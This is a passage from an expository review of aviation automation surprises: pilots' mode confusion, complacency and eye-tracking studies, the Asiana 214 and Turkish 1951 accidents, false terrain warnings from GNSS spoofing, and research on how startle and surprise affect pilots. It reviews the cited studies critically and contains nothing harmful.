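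A wrong assumption about the pilot is harder to guard against. For the autopilot with the hidden altitude, Rushby first assumed a pilot who thinks capture mode always takes the aircraft to the selected altitude. The search found the surprise the 1989 crew had reported, a climb without limit. He then based the pilot's model on the training manual, which implied that turning the knob returned the autopilot to vertical speed mode, so that the aircraft would level off only at an altitude still ahead of it. This time the search found only the opposite surprise, in which the pilot expects the climb to continue but the aircraft descends to the new altitude.

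An analyst who assumed that pilots think as the manual does would have missed the event that had already happened. If the analyst had assumed that pilots knew the hidden altitude, the program would have found no mismatch. Finding no mismatch means that the automation agrees with the assumed mental model, so the result is only as useful as that assumption. Rushby adds that the method does not cover a pilot who recalls the wrong model or has too much else to attend to. Simulator trials with real pilots cover both cases but can test only a few of the possible sequences. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulations of pilots and automation to use the strengths of each.

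This form of model checking suits programmed automation. A trained neural network may have nothing that corresponds to a mode, and an analyst would first have to build a simplified description of the network and show that the description was accurate. None of these studies did this.

### Trying predicted conflicts on pilots

Pizziol and colleagues wanted to avoid guessing at pilots' mistaken beliefs, so they used a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. One token marks the mode the autopilot is in, and another marks the mode the pilot thinks it is in. A mode change moves both tokens if the pilot knows about it, but only the autopilot's token if the pilot doesn't. In the second case, some later step that needs the two tokens together can never take place, and the analyst looks for such blocked steps.

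The researchers designed an autopilot, found three potential conflicts in it this way, and included these in a simulated flight for ten general aviation pilots. The pilots first had a tutorial and an hour of training, in which they encountered, explained and recovered from all three situations.

In the first conflict, the controller told the pilots to level off immediately because another aircraft was 600 feet above. The autopilot then began to climb at 1,000 feet per minute, because the speed was within 5 knots of the maximum. One pilot had slowed down and so avoided the problem. Eight of the other nine climbed too far, and all eight said afterwards that they had noticed neither the mode change nor the deviation, although the researchers had recorded one of them as detecting it. The eight pilots had been busy entering the controller's instructions.

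The second was easier. A brief overspeed disconnected the autopilot just before level-off. All ten noticed, and seven kept the deviation within 500 feet. Many had been watching the altimeter because they were close to their target altitude.

In the third, the pilots were descending when the speed again came close to the maximum. The autopilot's response was to climb, but climbing conflicted with the lower altitude the pilots had selected, so a second rule made it level off instead. Eight of the nine pilots who met this conflict noticed it, and one resolved it. Only one pilot said he understood what the autopilot was doing, and the others thought it had failed.

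The pilots knew that something unusual would happen and had recently practised these situations. Their results suggest that pilots can learn a rule in a lesson but fail to recognise it during a busy flight, especially when two rules act together. Airline pilots might have done better, because these pilots averaged only about 314 hours with automated cockpits. All the pilots also met the conflicts in the same order, and the first came during a busy climb, so the experiment cannot separate the difficulty of each conflict from the workload at the time.

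Pizziol and colleagues tested only mode changes that their analysis had flagged, so the trial supports the claim that flagged changes can cause trouble but does not show that unflagged ones are safe. They acknowledge that the method may miss conflicts. It also still makes an assumption about pilots' mental models, which is that pilots know the autopilot's rules and simply miss some of the signals. The MD-88 captain may not fit that assumption, because he seems either not to have known or to have forgotten what his input would do.

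### What pilots know about their autoflight systems

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied pilots' experience with the flight management system in service and ran a simulator experiment. They built the simulated flight around situations that pilots had already reported as difficult, so that the pilots' actions and answers would show what they understood and whether they were keeping track of the modes.

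The pilots were proficient in standard operations, which they had learned in ground training and then in service. In less usual situations, even those with considerable experience had trouble following what the system was doing, and they did not fully understand how its parts fitted together. Sarter and Woods attribute some of this to opaque interfaces. Because they chose the difficult situations deliberately, the experiment can identify gaps in pilots' knowledge but not how often those gaps matter on an ordinary flight.

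In a later study, *Understanding Pilots’ Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave 202 airline pilots written descriptions of events in which properly functioning automation had surprised a crew, and asked what had caused each one. The 178 pilots whose questionnaires were usable all answered the take-off question, and half of them answered each of the other questions.

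| Event | All explanations acceptable | None acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft overshoots the runway's radio beam after a sharp turn | 83% | 9% |
| In capture mode, the aircraft does not level off at a newly selected lower altitude and keeps climbing | 49% | 42% |
| The aircraft does not turn when the pilot selects a heading just after take-off | 48% | 32% |
| The aircraft does not join the new approach after a change of runway | 29% | 58% |
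| The aircraft misses the height limits on a programmed descent | 21% | 61% |

The remaining pilots gave a mixture of acceptable and unacceptable explanations. The percentages range from 21% to 83%. The abstract gives the range as 19% to 86%, which appears to be a mistake, because 19 and 86 are numbers of pilots in the results table.

Mauro and colleagues think the first event was easy because pilots face the same problem when flying by hand, where an aircraft that approaches the beam too fast and at too sharp an angle will also overshoot it. The capture and take-off events have no equivalent in manual flying. After take-off, the automation holds the runway track until the aircraft reaches a certain height. Most aircraft neither display this height nor let pilots change it. The last two events depend on calculations and stored data inside the flight management computer. For example, the computer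 stores approaches by runway, so a change of runway can leave a gap in the route, and the aircraft may then continue on its last heading.

Neither rank, flying hours nor the source of a pilot's training predicted the quality of the explanations, although the captains averaged about 10,900 hours and the first officers about 2,400. This fits Sarter and Woods's finding that some gaps in pilots' understanding persist despite time in service, perhaps because a pilot may see one of these events only rarely and never learn what caused it.

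The percentages don't measure how well the pilots would have coped. A pilot who proposed a fix without explaining the cause got no credit, even though the fix might have worked. The questionnaire also told pilots that some events might not apply to their aircraft type. The question about the descent was vague, since an aircraft can miss a height limit for many reasons. With only five events, it is hard to tell whether the pilots struggled with the automation's complexity or with how the questions described it.

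The scoring may also have been generous, because a mental model that explains a past event can still fail to predict the next one. A pilot who wrote that the aircraft was in capture mode and would not respond to a new altitude gave roughly the explanation that Mauro and colleagues have in mind. But on the autopilot that Degani and Heymann studied, this belief would be wrong whenever the new altitude was above the hidden one.

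Mauro and colleagues want pilots to know what each mode controls, what data it uses, what its current target is and what it will do if it reaches or misses that target. This requires more than knowing which buttons to press, but less than an engineer's knowledge.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214 lost track of what the autothrottle was doing during a visual approach to San Francisco. The following account comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation.

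The Boeing 777 was too high. At about 1,600 feet, the pilot flying selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the altitude the crew has set. That altitude was 3,000 feet, which they would have needed if they abandoned the approach, so the autopilot began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to a mode labelled HOLD, in which it leaves the levers where they are and does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the new label.

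The pilot then lowered the nose, and with the engines at idle the aircraft came down quickly. When it reached the correct path and needed power again, the thrust levers stayed at idle. The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103 before the crew's late attempt to climb away. The tail struck the sea wall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

The pilot flying told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow. This was a reasonable generalisation about the 777. Its autothrottle controls speed in most modes, and it can even engage by itself if it is armed but inactive and the speed becomes too low. Like the MD-88 captain, he was relying on a rule that usually worked, but his own input had just put the autothrottle in HOLD, from which it does not engage by itself.

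Mode confusion was only part of the cause of the accident. The investigators concluded that the probable cause was the crew's mismanagement of the descent, the unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and a late decision to abandon the approach. They listed one contributing factor as the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately. The cockpit displays showed the falling airspeed throughout, so the crew could have recovered without understanding HOLD. But a pilot who thinks the automation is protecting the speed has less reason to check it.

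### Displays that show what will happen next

Eye-tracking studies have measured how often pilots look at the mode labels, but a pilot who reads "HOLD" correctly may still not know what it means for the aircraft's speed. With a predictive display, the pilot has less of this to work out.

Cockpits already have some displays of this kind. On many airliners, an arc on the map shows where the aircraft will reach the selected altitude at its present rate of climb. In the climb to 10,000 feet, however, the arc would look normal right up to 10,000, because it doesn't show whether the autopilot will stop the climb there. To be useful in this case, a display would have to use the autopilot's logic as well as the aircraft's motion.

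Degani and Heymann suggest two remedies for the autopilot with the hidden altitude. One is to display that altitude, but the pilot would still have to compare it with the new one while flying. The other is an indicator that shows whether the aircraft will level off. Rushby proposes a light beside the altitude window for this purpose. A pilot could use it without comparing the altitudes or knowing the rule behind it.

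Model checking can test part of such a design. Rushby gave his repaired MD-88 design a light that was on whenever a level-off was armed. He then added an event in which the simulated pilot's memory flipped between "armed" and "not armed". As long as the simulated pilot read the light before every input, the models of the pilot and the automation agreed after every input. This shows that the light carries enough information to correct a lapse of memory, but not that real pilots would look at it each time.

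Pizziol and colleagues suggest displaying an explanation when the automation overrules a command. For the descent that puzzled most of their pilots, the message could read "Level-off because speed is excessive and vertical speed is inconsistent." They did not test this idea. A sentence takes longer to read than a label, so the message would need testing under heavy workload before anyone could say it helps.

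NASA researchers tested a related idea with airline pilots in a simulator in the 1990s. Their display described the goal of the vertical guidance instead of naming the control modes. One group flew with the ordinary labels, a second took a course on the guidance logic first, and a third had both the course and the new display. The course improved the pilots' performance, and adding the display improved it further. No group had the display without the course, so the experiment cannot show how much the display would help a pilot who had never learned the logic.

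## Why pilots notice a failure late

A better display helps only if a pilot looks at it, and people tend to look less often at equipment that has been working. Researchers call it complacency when people check equipment less than its reliability warrants. In the experiments, people with several tasks gave little attention to the one a machine was already doing, which is more ordinary than the laziness the word suggests. The experiments and the accidents that prompted them involved programmed automation, not machine learning.

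### A machine that usually works

In two experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simple simulation on a personal computer. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored a set of gauges and corrected most of the faults. The participants had to catch the faults that the program missed.

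*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the first of these experiments. The 24 participants faced 16 faults in every ten-minute block. When the program detected a fault, a red light came on and the program fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the drifting pointer and press a key.

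Half the participants had a program with constant reliability, which missed two faults in every block for some of them and seven for the others. The rest had a program that alternated between two and seven misses per block. Detection rates in the two groups did not differ significantly in the first block. After the fourth block, participants with the alternating program caught more than 80% of its misses, while detection stayed low among those with a constant program.

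The average number of misses was the same in both halves of the experiment, so extra practice does not explain why the alternating group did better. The participants whose program always missed seven faults out of 16 did no better than those whose program always missed two. People seem to have checked an unchanging program less carefully even when it missed many faults. When the program stopped correcting faults altogether in the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still did worse than the alternating group.

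In the 1993 study, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught the program's misses very efficiently, however reliable the program was. The effect therefore seems to require competing work, at least in half-hour sessions.

The instructions probably contributed to the low detection rates. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel while also supervising the program. Both groups received these instructions, so they cannot explain the difference between the groups. A more serious limitation is that even the better program missed a fault every five minutes on average, far more often than airline equipment fails. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could also limit performance with automation that was 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

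### What 747 pilots looked at

Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an eye-tracking study of airline pilots in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes the design. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines each flew an hour-long trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with an experimenter acting as the other pilot. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, then tested their knowledge of the automation.

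Mumaw, Billman and Feary (2020), in *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness*, report how often the pilots failed to look at a mode label within 20 seconds of its changing:

| What changed the mode | Label not looked at |
|---|---|
| The pilot's own selection | 34% |
| The automation, as expected | 31% |
| The automation, less expectedly | 40% |

The system does not always do what a pilot would expect from the button, as the MD-88 captain found when he turned the vertical speed wheel. A pilot who has just pressed a button may still see no reason to check the label.

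Looking at the mode label did not always help pilots either. During cruise, the researchers arranged for the aircraft to be in a mode called VNAV ALT, in which it would fly past the top of descent without starting down. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode before that point. Of the other 16, nine looked at the mode label and did nothing. Mumaw and Billman write in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and did not understand why.

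Three times in each flight, the researchers also displayed a mode label that was wrong for the phase of flight and left it there for several minutes. That gave the 20 pilots 60 chances to notice. They looked at the false label on 31 occasions and called it out as wrong once. Some may have been thinking about something else, and others may not have known enough about the modes to see that the label was wrong. A few may have noticed but said nothing because the aircraft was flying normally.

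Airlines often ask pilots to call out each mode change so that both know about it. Mumaw and colleagues describe a study by Björklund and others in which six crews each flew a Boeing 737 simulator between Amsterdam and London twice. The crews made only 146 callouts for 521 mode changes. In 114 of those callouts, the pilot spoke before looking at the label, so the other pilot heard what the first one expected to see, which still had to be checked against the label.

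A second pilot may not catch what the first misses, because both may be looking at the same instruments. Suppose each pilot has a 40% chance of missing an unexpected mode change. Both will miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4) if their attention is independent, but 40% of the time if they always look at the same things at the same time. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews and found that their attention was closer to the second case. With the autopilot on, both pilots looked less at the artificial horizon and more at the navigation display. Both shifted back when the autopilot was off, although the pilot monitoring could have covered the navigation display while the other flew.

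### Does more automation make failures worse?

If people check automation less as it does more, then more automation should improve routine performance but make people cope worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined data from 18 experiments. It ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a system moves from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, or does more of the work within any of these stages. A higher degree of automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and poorer performance after a failure. These declines were greatest once automation went from analysing information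 to choosing actions.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how rare failures are. If a fraction *p* of operations involve a failure, average performance is:

(1 − p) × routine performance + p × performance during a failure

Averages are a poor guide in aviation because they weigh small routine gains, such as saved fuel, against rare losses that may include the aircraft. If automation fails once in 10,000 operations, even a small routine gain can, on average, outweigh a large loss during failures.

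Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, doubted that the effect occurs outside simple laboratory tasks. They tested it with expert operators doing realistic process-control work in a full-scope simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that features of the simulation, the measures and the results made this a weak test. That reply does not refute Jamieson and Skraaning's wider objection, which they make in a response to another critic, David Kaber. They argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so no amount of data from simple systems will predict performance in complex ones.

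That objection seems too strong, because the 747 pilots were experts in a realistic simulator and still missed a great deal. But the study of those pilots did not compare different degrees of automation, so it is not evidence for the lumberjack effect. An experiment that finds no difference may also have been too small or insensitive to detect one. The meta-analysis is a good reason for designers to test how people cope with failures, but they cannot use it to predict how much worse an airline crew will do with one more automated function.

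### Too much trust, or the wrong picture

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker compare two explanations of why people notice automation failures late. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed the first, based on trust, in 2010. While nothing contradicts a person's trust in the automation, the potential for complacency grows and attention drifts elsewhere. The same process can produce automation bias, in which someone follows a wrong recommendation, or takes the absence of an alert to mean that all is well, despite contrary evidence. A single visible failure may then reduce trust considerably.

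Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) explain late detection in terms of sensemaking, the effort to find an explanation that fits events. A pilot interprets each reading using their current understanding of the situation, called a frame. The pilot may miss readings that don't fit, or explain them away, until the mismatch becomes too large. The pilot is then surprised and has to question the frame, add to it or replace it.

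In De Boer and Dekker's survey, 180 Dutch pilots described an automation surprise. Of these, 59% said the surprise had not changed their trust in the automation, and only 9% reported a loss of trust in the upper half of a six-point scale. Of the 176 who said how they discovered the surprise, 7% learned of it from an alert, 5% learned of it from a colleague, and the rest noticed it themselves. De Boer and Dekker took both results as support for sensemaking over the trust model, which they read as predicting a marked loss of trust and discovery through alerts or colleagues.

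Neither inference is secure. Many surprises give a pilot no reason to trust the equipment less. For example, the pilot who was surprised by a turn back towards the start of an approach knew why the aircraft had turned. The survey also recorded who noticed each problem, not how long it took. A complacent pilot may still notice a problem without help, but later than an attentive one would. Nor could the survey include surprises that nobody ever noticed.

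The statistical tests do not help much in choosing between the two explanations. They show that the answers were not spread evenly over the available options, which would have meant about 30 pilots at each point on the trust scale, but neither explanation predicts an even spread.

The third comparison concerns causes, and here the percentages have different denominators. Pilots could tick several causes, and they gave 315 for the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker report that too much trust or complacency accounted for 38 of them, or 12%. That is a share of causes. The 63% for system malfunction has to be a share of events, because 63% of 315 would be more malfunctions than there were events. The figures for manual input and lack of knowledge appear to be shares of events too. Putting them all on the same basis changes the order:

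| Cause | Times listed | Share of 180 events | Share of 315 causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System malfunction | about 113 | 63% | 36% |
| Wrong manual input | about 43 | 24% | 14% |
| Too much trust or complacency | 38 | 21% | 12% |
| Lack of system knowledge | about 34 | 19% | 11% |
| Lack of situational awareness | 25 | 14% | 8% |

Pilots listed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, the cause that the sensemaking account is supposed to predict. De Boer and Dekker's conclusion therefore depends heavily on their view that most of the "malfunctions" were misunderstandings. Even where they are right, the pilot may also have failed to check the system. In a separate question about surprises in general, pilots rated lack of knowledge slightly higher, at an average of 3.1 out of 6 against 2.9 for too much trust.

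The two explanations probably describe different parts of the same problem. Too much trust could explain why pilots often did not look at the 747's mode labels. It is a weaker explanation for the nine who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing, because they seem to have misunderstood the mode. Surveys cannot separate these cases well, because pilots are unlikely to remember what they did not look at.

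### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

The Dutch Safety Board's accident investigation found that a faulty height reading led to an unnoticed loss of speed on a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one read −8 feet when the aircraft was almost 2,000 feet up. The autothrottle used the left altimeter and was designed to reduce power to idle just before touchdown, so it pulled the thrust levers back. The label "RETARD" appeared on the pilots' displays. The autopilot in use, which used the working right altimeter, kept following the approach path and raised the nose to stay on it as the speed fell.

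The idle power looked normal at first. Controllers had turned the aircraft towards the runway at a point where it had to descend to the approach path from above, and pilots expect low power when they need to lose height and speed. Once the aircraft had reached the path and slowed to its target speed, the power should have increased. The crew were still busy with the landing checklist, and none of the three pilots noticed in time that it had not. At about 460 feet, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column, warned that the aircraft was close to stalling. The crew's recovery came too late, and the aircraft hit a field short of the runway. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

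Mumaw and Billman cite the accident as an example of pilots going too long without checking an important reading. Complacency could explain the lapse, since the crew evidently relied on the autothrottle to hold the speed. Sensemaking could explain it at least as well, because the crew had a good explanation for the idle power, and that explanation stopped being true without any obvious signal. The altimeter had also set off false landing gear warnings earlier in the approach. The crew connected these with the altimeter but did not realise the autothrottle was using the same readings, and the manuals available to them did not explain the link.

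### When the warning is false

An alarm is the usual remedy for late noticing, but it works only if pilots believe it. Suppose a terrain warning system never misses a real danger, that such a danger arises on one flight in a million, and that false warnings occur on one flight in 10,000. The probability that a given warning is real is then:

1 in 1,000,000 ÷ (1 in 1,000,000 + 1 in 10,000) ≈ 1%

If false warnings become ten times as common, the share of warnings that are real falls to about 0.1%, even though the system still catches every real danger. These numbers are invented, but they show why an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Pilots who have learned this from experience may hesitate when a warning is real.

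Interference with satellite navigation now causes this problem. Modern terrain warning systems look ahead by comparing the aircraft's position, usually from satellite signals, with a stored map of the ground. Jamming drowns out the signals and may stop the look-ahead function from working. Spoofing replaces them with false ones, which can put the aircraft in the wrong place or at the wrong height on the map. The system may then issue a "pull up" warning while the aircraft is cruising far above any mountain because, as on flight 1951, the automation is following its rules with a bad input.

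IATA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency said in June 2025 that losses of satellite signal had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. That figure reflects the spread of interference but does not count false terrain warnings. A working group convened by OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Its report described repeated false terrain warnings and pilots' declining confidence in the system.

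This is good evidence of exposure and of pilots' concern, but it does not measure how much more slowly crews respond to a real warning. Accidents alone cannot show this either, because distrust is only one reason pilots ignore warnings. Mumaw and Billman describe crashes in which a pilot, probably disoriented, kept pushing the nose down while the terrain alert sounded, sometimes for as long as 10 seconds. They think these pilots were unaware of the alert.

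A crew at 37,000 feet over flat country can safely conclude that a terrain warning is false. Some crews switch off the look-ahead function to stop the noise, which leaves them without its protection until they turn it back on. Judging a warning is harder later in the same flight, when the crew descends in cloud towards an airport among mountains. The effects of spoofing can persist after the aircraft leaves the affected area, so the next warning may also be false, but if it is real, the crew may have only seconds to respond.

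## What startle and surprise do to a pilot's thinking

Startle is a fast bodily and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening stimulus. Surprise is the recognition that events do not match what one expected. People in aviation often use the words interchangeably, but either reaction can occur without the other. For example, lightning can startle a pilot who knew thunderstorms were nearby, and an aircraft that stays level past its top of descent can surprise a crew without startling them.

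According to Landman's doctoral thesis, *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit* (2019), the difference between startle and surprise matters for training. Pilots might benefit from relaxation techniques or from getting used to shocks if startle causes most of the problems, but they need help making sense of baffling situations if surprise is the main cause. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* reports on training meant for both.

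The experiments on this question studied how people react to startling or surprising events. Automation caused few of those events, and systems built on machine learning caused none.

### From reflex to explanation

The startle reflex begins about 14 milliseconds after the stimulus, according to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*. The eyes blink, the face and neck muscles tighten, and the person stops what they were doing. They then look for the source to see whether there is a real threat. If there isn't, the reaction fades.

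If there does seem to be a threat, a stress response follows. The amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, triggers the release of adrenaline and later of cortisol. Heart rate and breathing speed up. Stress also seems to make it harder for people to direct their attention towards their goals and easier for a stimulus to capture it. A stressed pilot would therefore find it harder to keep a plan in mind or to ignore an alarm that no longer matters.

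Surprise is slower than startle. It interrupts the pilot's routine and starts sensemaking, the search for an explanation. That search depends on goal-directed attention, which startle reduces, so a pilot who is both startled and surprised has less attention for working out what is happening.

### A model of both reactions

In 2017, Landman and colleagues published a model that combines startle and surprise. In the model, a pilot repeatedly perceives something, judges what it means, acts and perceives the result. The pilot relies on a frame throughout this cycle, as in Rankin, Woltjer and Field's account of late detection. In familiar situations, the frame makes judgement fast and almost automatic.

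A pilot is startled when this fast judgement classes a stimulus as a threat. If the pilot understands the stimulus, as with lightning in a storm, the frame still fits and the cycle continues. When events no longer fit the frame, the pilot is surprised, and judgement becomes slow and effortful.

Suppose an aircraft loses speed while the pilot believes the autothrottle is holding it. The pilot might keep this frame by deciding that the airspeed reading is wrong, or add to it, for example by concluding that the autothrottle is working but ice is increasing the drag. If the autothrottle is not controlling speed at all, as on Asiana flight 214, the pilot has to replace the frame, which Landman calls reframing. People tend to avoid reframing, possibly because it takes the most effort.

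Stress makes reframing harder because it reduces working memory and the ability to switch between tasks. It also makes people favour familiar explanations. A pilot who has given up one frame but not found another may react to one thing at a time without a plan.

Landman applies the model to several events, including the loss of Air France flight 447. The clearest example involving automation is an incident near Brisbane in 2013. A Boeing 737 approaching the airport at night climbed unexpectedly because the crew had earlier selected an autopilot mode by mistake. They noticed quickly and disconnected the autopilot. Later in the descent, the aircraft began to bank left because the rudder was slightly deflected and the autopilot was no longer correcting for it. The crew blamed the autopilot again, and took 80 seconds to realise it was not engaged. In Landman's account, they applied the explanation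 that had just worked because it was the easiest to recall, even though it did not fit the new problem.

This is plausible, but a model that allows several causes for the same mistake can explain almost any accident afterwards, so its predictions are a better test. One prediction is that a wrong frame can change how people read an instrument. In two experiments, Landman gave non-pilots a false expectation about which way an aircraft was banked, then asked them to level it using the artificial horizon. Some rolled it the wrong way, too quickly for the mistake to come from being overwhelmed.

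### The same stall, expected and unexpected

The model also predicts that pilots will perform a procedure less well when they do not expect to need it, even if they have just practised it. Landman, Groen and colleagues tested this in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017) with 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours. The pilots had to recover from an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.

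After a briefing, the pilots practised eight recoveries in a moving simulator, four of them from stalls. They then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. Each time, a strong tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator quietly trimmed the nose up. In the expected condition, the researchers told the pilots that a stall would occur as they crossed a landmark. In the unexpected condition, they told the pilots that this part of the session was about illusions of motion, and that they should climb at the landmark and notice how it felt. Just before the landmark, they also asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle levers, so that they were looking away from the instruments when the stall began. The order of the two conditions varied between pilots.

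The simulator's recordings showed whether each pilot met four criteria based on the American regulator's recovery procedure. By convention, an effect size (*d*) of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Criterion | Met when expected | Met when unexpected | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengage the autothrottle at least two seconds before large control inputs | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 0.69 |
| Start by lowering the nose, without strong roll or rudder inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 1.23 |
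| Lower the nose enough, for long enough, to prevent further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 0.61 |
| Use the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0.85 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Fourteen pilots met fewer criteria when the stall was unexpected, six met the same number, and none met more. Every pilot still recovered safely. They lost an average of 1,693 feet in the unexpected stall and 1,508 feet in the expected one.

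On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' average surprise rating rose from 1.4 in the expected stall to 8.4 in the unexpected one. Startle also rose, from 1.2 to 4.3, so the experiment does not show that surprise caused the whole difference. Stress alone is an unlikely explanation, because anxiety ratings did not differ significantly and heart rates rose by about 14 beats per minute in both stalls. Reframing is a better explanation; one pilot said afterwards that he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch". The model also implies that pilots would be more confused in the unexpected stall, but their confusion ratings were only slightly higher, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

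Distraction is harder to separate from surprise. Pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond to the unexpected stall and 2.0 seconds to respond to the expected one, partly because they first had to look back at the instruments. This delay may also have caused some of the missed steps. The simulated aircraft tended to drop a wing if the pilot didn't stop the stall, which would tempt a pilot who responded late to roll the wings level before lowering the nose. The pilots were also far from proficient. Only about half met most of the criteria even when they knew the stall was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that thorough training might make the procedure resistant to surprise.

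### Measuring startle and surprise separately

In *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate startle from surprise statistically. Twenty-six professional pilots with between 280 and 25,500 flying hours each flew eight short scenarios alone in a moving simulator of a Piper Seneca, a light aircraft with two propellers.

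During each scenario, the pilots heard a number from 0 to 9 every two and a half seconds. They clicked a button on the control column once for an odd number and twice for an even one. The researchers told them to put flying first and used the task to measure how much mental capacity they had left. The main measure was each pilot's average response time for correct answers to the ten numbers after the event, minus their response time when sitting on the runway. After each scenario, the pilots completed questionnaires that scored their startle and surprise from 1 to 5.

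| Scenario | Startle | Surprise | Added response time | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right engine fails | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 s | −30 |
| Left flap fails to extend | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 s | −13 |
| Cargo slides back with a loud noise and the nose pitches up | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 s | −13 |
| Bird strike sets off a false stall warning | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 s | −10 |
| Primary flight display goes black | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 s | −2 |
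| Lightning strikes at night | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 s | −5 |
| Normal take-off | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 s | −2 |
| Normal landing | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 s | −2 |

Lightning was the most startling event, yet it slowed the pilots no more than a normal take-off. The three events with the slowest responses were those in which the pilots had to counter an unexpected movement of the aircraft by hand. To separate startle from such differences, Chen and colleagues fitted a model that gave each scenario and each pilot an adjustment of their own:

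added response time (s) = constant + 0.049 × startle + 0.002 × surprise + scenario adjustment + pilot adjustment + unexplained remainder

Responses were 49 milliseconds slower for each additional point of rated startle (*p* = 0.005). Surprise ratings were not significantly associated with response time (a difference of 2 milliseconds per point, *p* = 0.89), and neither rating was significantly associated with accuracy.

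The effect sizes were 0.363 for startle and 0.012 for surprise. Chen and colleagues report dividing each coefficient by the total variance, but these values are correct only if they divided by the standard deviation, which is about 0.135 seconds. Each additional point of startle was therefore associated with a delay of roughly a third of a standard deviation, and moving from the bottom to the top of the scale would add about 0.2 seconds. An engine failure added 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, even after adjusting for startle and surprise, so having to control the aircraft seems to have mattered more than being startled.

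A fifth of a second is a small delay. Its importance depends on whether slow clicking indicates a wider loss of capacity, such as failing to take in a radio call, and the experiment did not measure such a loss. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the pilots rated their startle after each scenario, and those who had struggled may have remembered the event as more of a shock. The same problem affects the NASA incident reports that Sharma and Ganuthula searched. Loss of aircraft control was 2.4 times as prevalent in reports that mentioned startle or surprise as in the rest, but losing control can itself startle a pilot.

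More experienced pilots slowed down less, with a correlation of −0.60 between flying hours and added response time. Age had almost the same correlation, and older pilots generally had more experience, so the data cannot separate the effects of age and experience. Experience is the more likely explanation because reactions usually slow with age.

### Why surprise may still do harm

Surprise could still be harmful, because the standard error of its estimate is compatible with anything from responses about 22 milliseconds faster per point to about 25 milliseconds slower. The slower figure is half the estimate for startle.

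The scenario adjustments may also have removed part of the effect. Responses were slower in the more surprising of the eight scenarios, with a correlation of 0.72, but those scenarios were also more startling, and several required hand flying. Eight scenarios are too few to separate these influences. The model adjusts for all such differences between scenarios, so it compares people who were more or less surprised by much the same event.

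The events may not have required much reframing either. A pilot whose display goes black is surprised but knows at once what has happened, and can use the backup display. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events were not complex enough to make finding an explanation very demanding. Many automation surprises are more obscure, like the autopilot that returned to a climb because of an altitude no display showed.

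The number task also measures speed, but surprise may typically do harm by leading pilots to a wrong explanation. The MD-88 captain who said "Oops, it didn't arm" reached a wrong explanation within seconds, and he might still have done the number task without delay. Recovering from an unexpected stall is a better test in this respect because it measures whether pilots did the right things in the right order.

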